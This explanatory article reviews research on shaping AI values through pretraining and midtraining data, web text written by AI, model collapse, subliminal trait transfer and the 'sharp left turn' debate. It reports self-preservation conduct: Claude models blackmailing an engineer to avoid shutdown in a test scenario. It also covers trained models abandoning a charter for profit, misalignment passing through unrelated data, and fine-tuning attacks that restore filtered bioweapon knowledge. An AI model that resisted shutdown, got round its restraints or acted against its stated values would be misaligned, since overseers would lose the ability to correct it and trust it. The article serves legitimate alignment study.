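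In the experiment, the average offensiveness score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with labels. Deletion also helped, but labelling gave the best balance between clean output and general ability, and the labelled models did about as well as ordinary ones on standard language tests. Labelling only the last 1.6 billion tokens, or the last 330 million, reduced offensive text much less. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds that models labelled throughout tended to do better when researchers searched for prompts that would provoke bad output. These networks were too small to make useful assistants, so the experiment couldn't show whether the benefit would survive post-training.

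### Rewriting the worst of the web

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues combined all four methods in models of 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful pages. One rewrite turned the caption of a lynching postcard into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was. They turned the worst pages into dialogues where one speaker politely refuses a harmful request, and then into articles about the ethics involved. They also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages, so that a program could later steer the model away from continuations likely to produce the tag.

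Before post-training, the resulting model complied with 11% of harmful requests, compared with 44% for an ordinary one. Safety training then brought both close to zero, so a test at that point would have found no benefit from the special pretraining. The gap returned when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school maths problems unrelated to safety. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the maths training.

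| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on ethics | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning tags | about 8% |

Deleting harmful text, with no other change, made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. When they used the tags only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, so the timing mattered too. The full method didn't noticeably lower scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

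However, the refusal dialogues closely resemble post-training data, so some of the gain may come from starting safety training earlier and doing more of it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for early safety training than for cleaning up web data.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Deletion works better when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion weights. Their simplest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

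The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects but showed no visible loss of other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models that had learned the material and then received safety training, which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

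Removing text from the training data may work better for keeping out facts than for preventing bad conduct. Later training cannot uncover a laboratory method that the model has never seen, whereas a model could pick up rudeness or dishonesty from almost any kind of text. But filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt contained the relevant passage. A technique that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material reduced this problem, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt.

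O'Brien's group also tried adding false information about the dangerous subjects, which should have made the models even less useful to an attacker, but it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough biology to guess some answers. Guessing can work well on multiple-choice tests, and choosing the longest answer to every question on the original test would have scored 46%. The group used harder versions for their main results. They didn't turn the models into chatbots, so the study doesn't show how filtering interacts with full post-training. A much more capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

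Deletion also takes the knowledge away from legitimate users. In July 2026 Anthropic described an alternative that confines knowledge with both good and bad uses to particular modules of a network, which a developer can switch on or off.

### Text about AI

People have written a lot about AI systems that lie to their makers or seize power. If a model learns from this text how AIs behave, and then learns in post-training that it is an AI, it might behave that way too. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

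Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models of 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. One received ordinary text, and another received text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, such as news stories, lectures and film plots, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the current AI's goals. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

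| Pretraining text | Scenarios the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones. All four models then went through the same post-training, supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning. After this, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. But the model trained on stories about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one, which suggests that such stories are not simply harmful.

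Adding the good documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, but some scores fell further. When the documents were present throughout pretraining, the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these drops may be due to chance.

They also found that the documents worked nearly as well when added late in training. With a tenth as many, all in the final 1% of base-model training, the post-trained model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included from the start. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes 3-billion-weight models that received the intervention from the first token. As with the biases in the swapping experiment, the effect barely showed in the base models, which scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values,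 compared with 49.3% for ordinary models. After both received the same post-training, designed to bring out the intended persona, the scores were 66.7% and 55.2%.

The weakness in Tice's experiment is the test. For each scenario in the first column, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI made the right choice and explained why. The other scenarios had no documents of their own but used the same two-option format. Choosing the better of two written options is very different from behaving well over a long task with access to email and a company's files.

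### Larger models and harder tests

Korbak later tested Tice's documents at OpenAI on a much larger model, similar in size to o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports the results. The researchers trained one copy of a base model on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on maths, programming and reasoning, without any safety training.

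On Tice's own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On most conversational tests, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and both did at least as well as no documents. When the models acted as agents, their average scores were about the same. The OpenAI researchers suggest that the documents made alignment more noticeable to the model, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly. They also acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

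Anthropic had better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why earlier Claude models, placed in a fictional company, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any tasks that used tools. The researchers think that in the unfamiliar setting the models fell back on pretraining, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and did what an AI in such a story would do. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

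Researchers wrote documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the values Claude should have, and stories about AIs that live up to them. None of the stories dealt with blackmail. Training on this material before fine-tuning cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation to misbehave lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but transcripts that also explained the ethics lowered it to about 3%.

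At least two differences could explain why the companies got different results. Anthropic's documents described the character the model would later play, while OpenAI's were about assorted fictional AIs. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only ability. The results are compatible if the effects of such documents last when later training reinforces them and fade when it doesn't, but neither company tested the other's method.

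### When later training disagrees

*Model Spec Midtraining* gives the clearest example of how added text can shape a model's values. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers trained models on documents explaining how they should behave and why. The documents shaped what the models learned from fine-tuning, so two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if their documents explained the behaviour differently. Anthropic reports that adding 41 million tokens of such documents beat fine-tuning alone at every fine-tuning set size tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

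Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the point where this prior fails. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some first trained on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter, which gives each job to the qualified crew with the fewest jobs that year, whatever its price. Others trained on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which both approaches chose the same crew. When the two approaches called for different crews, the largest model, which had 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter text, and chose the profitable crew 92% of the time if it had trained on the profit text.

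The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so the only examples that distinguished them favoured profit. Real post-training probably contains many examples that favour an unintended motive, since developers can't check every reward.

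The documents were also a poor substitute for demonstrations. When fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the documents. For a model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents. In a similar experiment with an invented version of Python, models followed the undemonstrated rules less and less as fine-tuning went on.

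After the 2% change, the model still described the charter accurately and was about as likely as before to say it preferred following rules to making money. In another experiment, Baines's group replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and the benefit of having read about the charter mostly disappeared. Models that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew. Kutasov's group found a smaller gap between knowledge and behavior in Claude, which answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself.

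Pretraining rewards a model for predicting descriptions of good conduct, which it can do without learning to behave that way. Natural selection acted on animals' behavior itself, because only what an animal did could affect how many young it left. Tests like Tice's, which ask a model to choose between written options, are therefore weak evidence about what the model will do when it has a task to finish and a reward to earn.

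Baines's task is simple and invented, and the researchers ran most conditions only once. They used publicly known methods and expect the large companies to have better ones. But Kutasov and colleagues, who work at one of those companies, accept a similar limit. They don't claim that their documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

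## What happens when chatbot text enters the next model's training data?

People paste chatbot answers into blogs, reviews and company websites, and crawlers collect those pages for the next round of pretraining, whether or not developers want chatbot text in their training sets. A habit that one model learned in post-training could then appear in a successor's base model, before any post-training. This resembles the Baldwin effect, in which learned behaviour becomes innate over many generations.

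### How learned behaviour becomes innate

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated the effect with a simple organism. Its 20 genes each control one connection in a small neural network. A gene can set its connection correctly, set it wrongly, or leave it open for the organism to set by trial and error. The network helps the organism reproduce only if all 20 connections are right, so having 19 right is no better than having none.

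If no gene could stay open, evolution would have to hit on one combination in 1,048,576 by luck. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, notes that 1,000 organisms breeding for 50 generations would try only 50,000. But each of Hinton and Nowlan's organisms also gets up to 1,000 random guesses at its open connections, and it stops guessing once it finds the right setting. Turney gives its fitness, which determines how often it mates, as

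$$F = 1+\frac{19\,(1000-i)}{1000}$$

where $i$ is the number of guesses it used. An organism born with every connection right scores 20, and one that never succeeds scores 1. A single wrong gene makes success impossible. If $q$ connections are open and the rest are right, each guess has a 1 in $2^q$ chance of success, which gives these averages:

| Open connections (all others right) | Chance of success within 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
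|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 2 | Almost 100% | 19.9 |
| 0 | No guessing needed | 20 |

An organism with ten open connections scores six times as high as one with fifteen, although neither was born with the answer. Learning turns an isolated peak of fitness into a slope that selection can climb one gene at a time. Children inherit the genes their parents were born with, not what their parents learned. The right genes spread because organisms that have more of them learn sooner.

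In the first generation, half of the genes were open, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong, so only about 3 organisms in 1,000 had no wrong gene. After 50 generations, no wrong genes were left, 55% of genes were right and 45% were still open. So many stayed open because, as the table shows, going from five open connections to none raises fitness by only 3%. Turney describes a later 500-generation run by Harvey in which the share of open genes kept falling but never reached zero. As with Grimmer's birds, this decline depends on the right answer staying the same from one generation to the next.

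Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, showed that a population can solve Hinton and Nowlan's problem without learning. Hinton and Nowlan had reported that such a population never did, and thought mating would break up the perfect combination faster than it could spread. But a perfect organism mates about 20 times, and about 1 in 19 of its offspring keeps the whole combination, so it slightly more than replaces itself. In Santos and colleagues' simulations without learning, the perfect combination took over in 14 of 100 runs. They also noted that there seemed to be no clear evidence of the Baldwin effect in nature. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) still finds that learning can make a behaviour far more likely to become innate, by several orders of magnitude in some conditions.

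A readiness to learn can also become innate. In *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018) evolved the starting weights and learning settings of deep networks, and the networks became able to learn new tasks from a few examples.

### Copying and selection

In the proposed parallel with evolution, post-training teaches one model to behave as an assistant, its answers reach the web, and the next base model learns to predict them. The result resembles the Baldwin effect, but the behaviour is passed on differently. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms inherit nothing their parents learned, whereas pretraining trains the new model to reproduce the learned behaviour found in web text.

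Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and most reject it as an account of genes. Hinton and Nowlan explain that it would be hard for an animal because its body would have to determine which genetic change, acting through growth and learning, would produce the behaviour it had just acquired. Pretraining doesn't have this problem, because gradient descent calculates directly which changes to the weights make a piece of text more likely. A new model usually starts from random weights, so it inherits its predecessor's text but not its weights. Human culture is a closer match than genetic inheritance, since children also learn from what earlier generations wrote.

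Selection can still enter the loop, because people don't publish everything a chatbot writes. Suppose that 10% of its answers are flattering, and that users are twice as likely to post a flattering answer as a blunt one. If the next model trains only on posted answers, the flattering share $p$ changes with each generation as

$$p_{\text{next}}=\frac{2p}{2p+(1-p)}$$

The same rule describes a gene whose carriers leave twice as many offspring as non-carriers. The share of flattering text goes from 10% to 18%, then 31%, and reaches 78% after five generations. If half of each training set is human text that stays 10% flattering, the share levels off at 25%.

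Published work on such loops agrees with this simple calculation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that generative models repeatedly retrained on their own curated outputs come to optimize human preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows this in an image generator, which produced more and more aeroplanes because its simulated users liked those pictures best. When an attacker manipulated the choices, adding a limited number of real images didn't protect the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also lets users' tastes shift towards what they have been shown. If training relied entirely on users' choices, whatever had an early lead eventually took over, but with enough outside data, the system settled into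 the same state wherever it began.

Users' choices favour whatever chatbot traits people like enough to post, which could be patience or flattery. A Baldwin effect would require selection for base models that learn the assistant's role quickly. Users' choices don't provide that, and neither do data filters, which select pages rather than models.

Selection of the right kind happens inside companies, when developers compare several pretraining recipes and keep the one that makes the best finished chatbot. This selection can work because base models differ in tendencies that appear only after fine-tuning, as the swapping experiment showed. But a company makes far fewer full-sized runs than the 50 generations of 1,000 organisms in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* argues for curating the training text repeatedly, which would make the copying of traits deliberate instead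 of accidental.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

Researchers estimate how much web text AI has written by running samples of web pages through detectors, programs that predict whether AI wrote a text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much pretraining text. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages by August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

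Detectors make mistakes in both directions. Almost every page from before 2022 that a detector flags must be a false alarm, and the main detector in the study, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the older English pages. On pages that mixed English with another language, it flagged 28.5%. It also missed about 28% of fully AI-written English texts in tests, and 64% of those in other languages. With a single detector, the correction for both kinds of mistake is

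$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

If Open Pangram flagged 25% of English pages, the true share would be $(0.25-0.045)/(0.725-0.045)$, or about 30%. Visokay's group used a version of this formula that lets the error rates vary with language, page length and type of site. The detection rate for other languages is the least reliable input, because the test texts covered only some languages and came from 2023 models.

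Other studies count different things. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) covers English pages from Common Crawl. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues' *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026) samples newly published websites from the Internet Archive. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports figures from the company Graphite on new articles.

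| Source | What it counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | A random sample of pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Pages from the July 2026 crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published websites, by mid-2025 | 35% |
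| Axios, citing Graphite | New articles since early 2025 | About half |

The AI-written share is higher among new pages than across the whole web, because the web still contains what people wrote before chatbots existed. The share across the whole web can therefore keep rising even though Graphite's estimate for new articles has stopped growing.

That doesn't explain why Visokay's estimate for English pages is more than three times Pew's, since both used Open Pangram on the same archive. Correcting Pew's 10% for the texts the detector misses would raise it only to about 14%. The rest of the gap must come from other choices, such as how high a score counts as AI writing and how long a page must be to be included.

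The AI-written share of a new model's training text may differ from a quarter, because developers filter and weight what they crawl. Visokay and colleagues found the most AI text, 27.5% of pages, on the sites that other sites link to least, such as those of small businesses. The figure was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and about 6% on American government and university domains. A developer who favours well-connected sites will take in less AI text.

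Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written web pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. They found no significant sign that the web was becoming less accurate as AI text spread. A model that learns from these pages is more likely to inherit a cheerful tone and a narrower range of ideas than any particular falsehood.

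Most of these pages also show little of how an assistant treats a user. A roofing company's AI-written home page teaches a model how a salesperson sounds. A posted conversation in which a chatbot refuses a dangerous request is much better evidence about the Assistant. In Vetter's experiments, pages about villains had little effect on the models until the researchers rewrote them as requests and answers, which suggests that this difference matters.

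### Do newer base models already act like assistants?

Users have reported that some base models call themselves ChatGPT, although other companies trained them, and that some refuse harmful requests. The refusals are weak evidence of chatbot text in the training data, since people wrote polite refusals long before 2022. The name is better evidence because nobody used it before ChatGPT's release. But it also appears in news stories, and the most famous chatbot's name is a good prediction of what a chatbot would call itself. A model can make that prediction without having a chatbot's habits.

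Developers also put assistant-like text into base models' training data on purpose. Olmo 3's midtraining data includes instructions, for example, so its base model might have learned to answer them even if its web data had contained no chatbot text.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* finds that newer base models are more human-like than older ones. This is indirect evidence that chatbot text on the web isn't strongly shaping base models, since we would otherwise expect them to become more like chatbots. But newer models also differ in size, design and choice of data, any of which could hide a small effect.

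A clean test would train two models with the same recipe, one on web text from before late 2022 and the other on recent text, and compare them before and after post-training. It would also help interpret older results. Lu and colleagues traced the Assistant to human characters in two base models, but both models date from 2024, so some of what they found might have come from text written by earlier chatbots.

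### Do traits grow from one model to the next?

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied this by training a chain of models, each on its predecessor's output. The researchers gave the first model one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism, contempt for humanity or a general tendency to misbehave. Each later model started from the same original weights, so the trait could pass only through the text. Another AI model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later.

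In the experiment closest to pretraining, models wrote free-form documents for their successors. The trait being tested grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials, and small changes could reverse the result. For example, Qwen3-32B became more misaligned when each round used 30 documents, but with 50 the trait stayed level or faded. When models learned from question-and-answer examples instead, a trait could last for 20 rounds without growing. Models in which a trait did grow tended to become incoherent, and one trained to be superstitiously optimistic ended up writing mostly lucky emojis.

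Preference tuning gave a different result. The researchers trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the original model, and this time they carried the weights over from round to round. The two traits they tested most, optimism and a mystical, emotional tone, grew steadily and became extreme in some runs. When every round started from the original weights, this growth mostly stopped. Selection seems to need lasting changes to act on, as it does in biology.

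These results suggest that the web amplifies bad traits poorly but may preserve both bad and good traits for many generations. The experiments used tens to thousands of documents, so we can't infer from them what happens with trillions of tokens. The risk is greater when a company keeps updating one chatbot with its users' preferences.

### Model collapse

Training on a model's output also loses information, even if the model has no bad habits. Suppose that one document in 100,000 expresses some minority view, and that a model reproduces this rate exactly. If the next training set consists of 100,000 of its documents, the chance that none contains the view is

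$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000}\approx 37\%$$

Once a view has disappeared from the training data, no later model in the chain can learn it. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models degrade over several rounds of training on earlier models' output, and they called this model collapse. Rare material disappears first, and errors accumulate. In one of their examples, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails by the ninth round.

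In their experiment, each model's output replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that the web doesn't work like this, because new pages join the old ones. A simple case shows why it matters. Suppose each generation estimates an average from $n$ data points, and that random sampling gives the first estimate an expected squared error of $E$. If each generation discards the old data and draws $n$ new points around the last estimate, the errors add up. If it keeps all the old data, generation $k$'s new points are only $1/k$ of the total, which shrinks their effect:

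$$\text{replace: } kE\qquad\qquad \text{keep: } E\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac1{k^2}\right)<1.65\,E$$

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original in the first case and about 1.6 times in the second. Gerstgrasser's group proved a result of this kind for linear regression and found the same pattern in small language models and image generators.

Keeping the old data limits random errors, but it is less effective against a consistent bias. If every model's output is slightly more flattering than its training data, the shifts all go the same way, and in the same simple case they add up as $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\dots$. This sum has no limit, but it grows very slowly, reaching about four times a single shift after 100 generations. Old human text therefore slows the drift in a model's inherited values but doesn't stop it.

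Machine-written text can also add new information to the training data. The essay *AI cannibalism* points out that a blog post written by a chatbot with access to someone's private documents may be the only public trace of those documents. Dolezal and colleagues add that nobody knows whether models degrade in the same way when they learn from many different models instead of from their own predecessors.

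Collapse would first remove the minority opinions, small languages and unusual moral traditions found in human text. A collapsed model would still have values, but they would be the values found in the most common kinds of writing. This might make the model more predictable, but it would make it a worse guide to what people as a whole care about.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a trait can pass between models through text unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The original model chose owls as its favourite animal about 12% of the time, and the fine-tuned copy chose them about 60% of the time. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed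 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

This happened only when the two models had the same starting point or very similar ones. The mathematics explains why. Let the shared starting weights be $\theta_0$, and suppose that learning a trait moved the first model, the teacher, to $\theta_0+\Delta$. On any input, its output then differs from the original by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how the output responds to each weight. If the second model, the student, takes one small step of size $\eta$ to imitate that output, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

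$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least never away from it, whatever the input is about. If they had started from different random weights, the same direction $\Delta$ would have a different effect in the student, so nothing would link the numbers to owls.

New base models usually start from fresh random weights, so they probably inherit little through this route from chatbot text on the web. The route matters more when a company trains one version of a model on another version's answers. Even if the company removes every objectionable sentence from those answers, the new version might still pick up the character of the model that wrote them. Honesty and carefulness may pass on in the same way.

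## Does the comparison predict that capabilities will outrun alignment?

Pessimists predict a "sharp left turn," a point at which an AI's capabilities extend to many new domains but its alignment does not. They base this on human evolution, in which people quickly gained wide abilities and didn't use them to pursue what evolution had selected for. How far this applies to language models depends on why it happened in humans and on which part of an AI's development corresponds to evolution.

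### The argument in steps

Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, makes the case for the forecast. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, directly and through relatives.
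2. The resulting brains could do far more than selection had ever tested. People reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.
3. Those brains didn't aim at fitness. They had hunger and a liking for sex, which led to surviving children under the conditions of the time. Once people could understand fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms.
4. Soares expects the same pattern in AI, because accurate thinking helps with almost any goal and many kinds of training teach it. Nothing comparable pulls a system's goal towards the one its developers want.
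5. A capable system also has reasons to get round its restraints. Whatever it wants, it will usually achieve more of it if nobody switches it off.
6. So at some point an AI's abilities will spread to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and the good behaviour it showed in training won't spread with them.

Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs learn to follow instructions, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly, so the company decides that alignment was easy. Then one system begins to generalise much further. Its training still keeps its beliefs accurate but no longer makes it accept being switched off.

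Step 4 matters most, because one species is only evidence that such an outcome is possible. To expect it again, we need a reason why abilities generalise and goals don't. Soares's reason is plausible for an AI that already pursues some goal consistently, but we can't infer from it how soon training produces such an AI.

The forecast is also hard to test. Soares says that good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him. He notes that chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that a cleverer chimp still wouldn't give up its hunger after learning about genetic fitness. He admits that sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects is already in. He could change his mind if we had a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed some capability threshold without a left turn, although he can't say which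 threshold.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which concentrates on step 3. They argue that companies grow AIs by training instead of designing them, so they get whatever drives happened to score well in training, and those drives can lead to strange results once the AI has more options. One of their examples is sucralose, which satisfies the taste for sugar that evolution gave us to get energy, but provides almost none. Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. His own plan for building powerful AIs safely relies on people controlling both the AIs' motivations and their options well enough to use their labour.

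### Where the leap would come from

The argument that capabilities will outrun alignment depends on there being a learner that gains abilities much faster than the process that built it. Researchers who match training with evolution in different ways would identify different learners.

If post-training corresponds to a lifetime, as Karpathy says, the leap in capabilities would come during long reinforcement learning, when a model practises tasks and may pick up methods that work far beyond those tasks. During this training, developers can stop a run, test the model and change the reward, whereas evolution couldn't intervene in anyone's life.

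If in-context learning corresponds to a lifetime, as in Buckman's version of the comparison, the leap in capabilities would happen within a prompt while the weights stayed the same. A very large leap would probably require agents to save notes and pass them on. Alignment could still fail without any change to the weights, since a long conversation can move a chatbot away from the character its developers trained.

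Byrnes counts all training of the weights as lifetime learning, which changes when the comparison predicts a leap in capabilities. Human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, but in that time people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons. The AI counterpart would be a model that keeps learning after its release without anyone supplying new training data or a better design. Today's models mostly stop learning when their training ends, so on this view the leap hasn't begun.

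AI-run research, in which AIs build better AIs, has no close human precedent. The human equivalent would be early humans breeding cleverer descendants. Soares says in a footnote that AI-run research could cause a sharp left turn but isn't what he means by the term, because people left other animals far behind without being able to redesign their own brains. Byrnes agrees that the two are different.

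| Assignment | Where the leap would come | What the argument predicts there | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining as evolution, post-training as a lifetime | Long reinforcement learning | Abilities spread beyond the practised tasks while inherited dispositions give way | Abilities have grown, and reinforcement learning has weakened some taught values, but developers could observe both |
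| Pretraining as evolution, in-context learning as a lifetime | Long prompts, or notes that agents pass on | New abilities and new conduct with unchanged weights | Real learning within a prompt, but limited and temporary |
| All weight training as a lifetime, engineers as evolution | Learning after release | An AI goes far beyond anything its designers tested | First experiments only, without reliable accumulation |
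| Pretraining between evolution and learning | No particular stage | No definite leap | Too vague to check |
| AIs take over the engineers' work | Between one model and the next | Faster progress, by a route that human evolution never took | Under way, with people still central |

### Why Pope thinks people leapt ahead

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* attributes the human leap in capabilities to culture. He argues that in other animals, whatever an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information to the next generation. People pass on part of what they learn, and because learning is much faster than natural selection, progress took off once that knowledge could accumulate.

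He supports this with a deliberately cautious estimate. Suppose that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

$$2\ \text{updates per second}\times 6.3\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds}\approx 1.2\ \text{billion updates}$$

Natural selection makes one update in the same time. If only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns enters the culture, that still leaves

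$$1.2\times10^{9}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}\approx 100{,}000$$

updates for each one that selection makes. Culture therefore advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

The one ten-thousandth figure is an assumption, and counting updates is a crude way to measure information. Much of what a brain learns in a second, such as where the cup is, isn't worth passing on, and selection acts on a whole population at once. But Pope's conclusion can hold even if the estimates are far off. If people kept only a millionth of what they learned, culture would still be more than 1,000 times faster than genes.

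The estimate shows that culture is fast once it exists. It doesn't explain how culture began, or why only one species has taken it so far.

### Does AI training have a similar reserve?

Pope argues that each animal went through billions of learning steps, but what it learned was lost when it died, so the first species that could keep that learning stood to gain enormously. He thinks AI companies have already made the equivalent gain. They tune the training method on small models and then put most of the computation into one large run, rather than splitting it among millions of small learners and deleting each one. For GPT-4, OpenAI could predict some results from models trained with 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 as much computation.

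Companies do start each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each one uses several times as much computation as the last. Suppose the multiple is $r$. All the earlier models together then used this fraction of the newest one's computation:

$$\frac1r+\frac1{r^2}+\frac1{r^3}+\dots=\frac{1}{r-1}$$

With $r=4$, reusing every earlier run perfectly would add only a third to the newest, which is nothing like a factor of 100,000.

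Pope also doubted that OpenAI's tuning of GPT-4 had used as much computation as the final run. Across the whole company, experiments now use far more computation than final runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The other 90% isn't a reserve in Pope's sense, because the results of the experiments go into the final run. Even if a company could recover all of it, the final run would have ten times as much computation.

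Pope's argument covers wasted computation better than wasted data. By Patel's estimate, a frontier model trains on at least 50,000 times as much text as a person takes in by adulthood, about the same factor Pope calculates for culture. A learning method as data-efficient as a person's, run on existing computers and text, might produce a very large leap in capabilities. Nobody has published such a method, and it might need far more computation per word. Still, it would be the same kind of event Pope describes, in which a fast learner gains access to resources that a less efficient process had accumulated.

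### The routes Pope leaves open

Pope accepts that AI progress could still become very fast in two ways. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out new training data, for instance by running and analysing biology experiments faster than human scientists can. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would suddenly introduce a learner many thousands of times faster than any before it. He also expects the gains to be less general, because he thinks people became generally capable by extending their culture into new fields over centuries. An AI would likewise need data from each new field.

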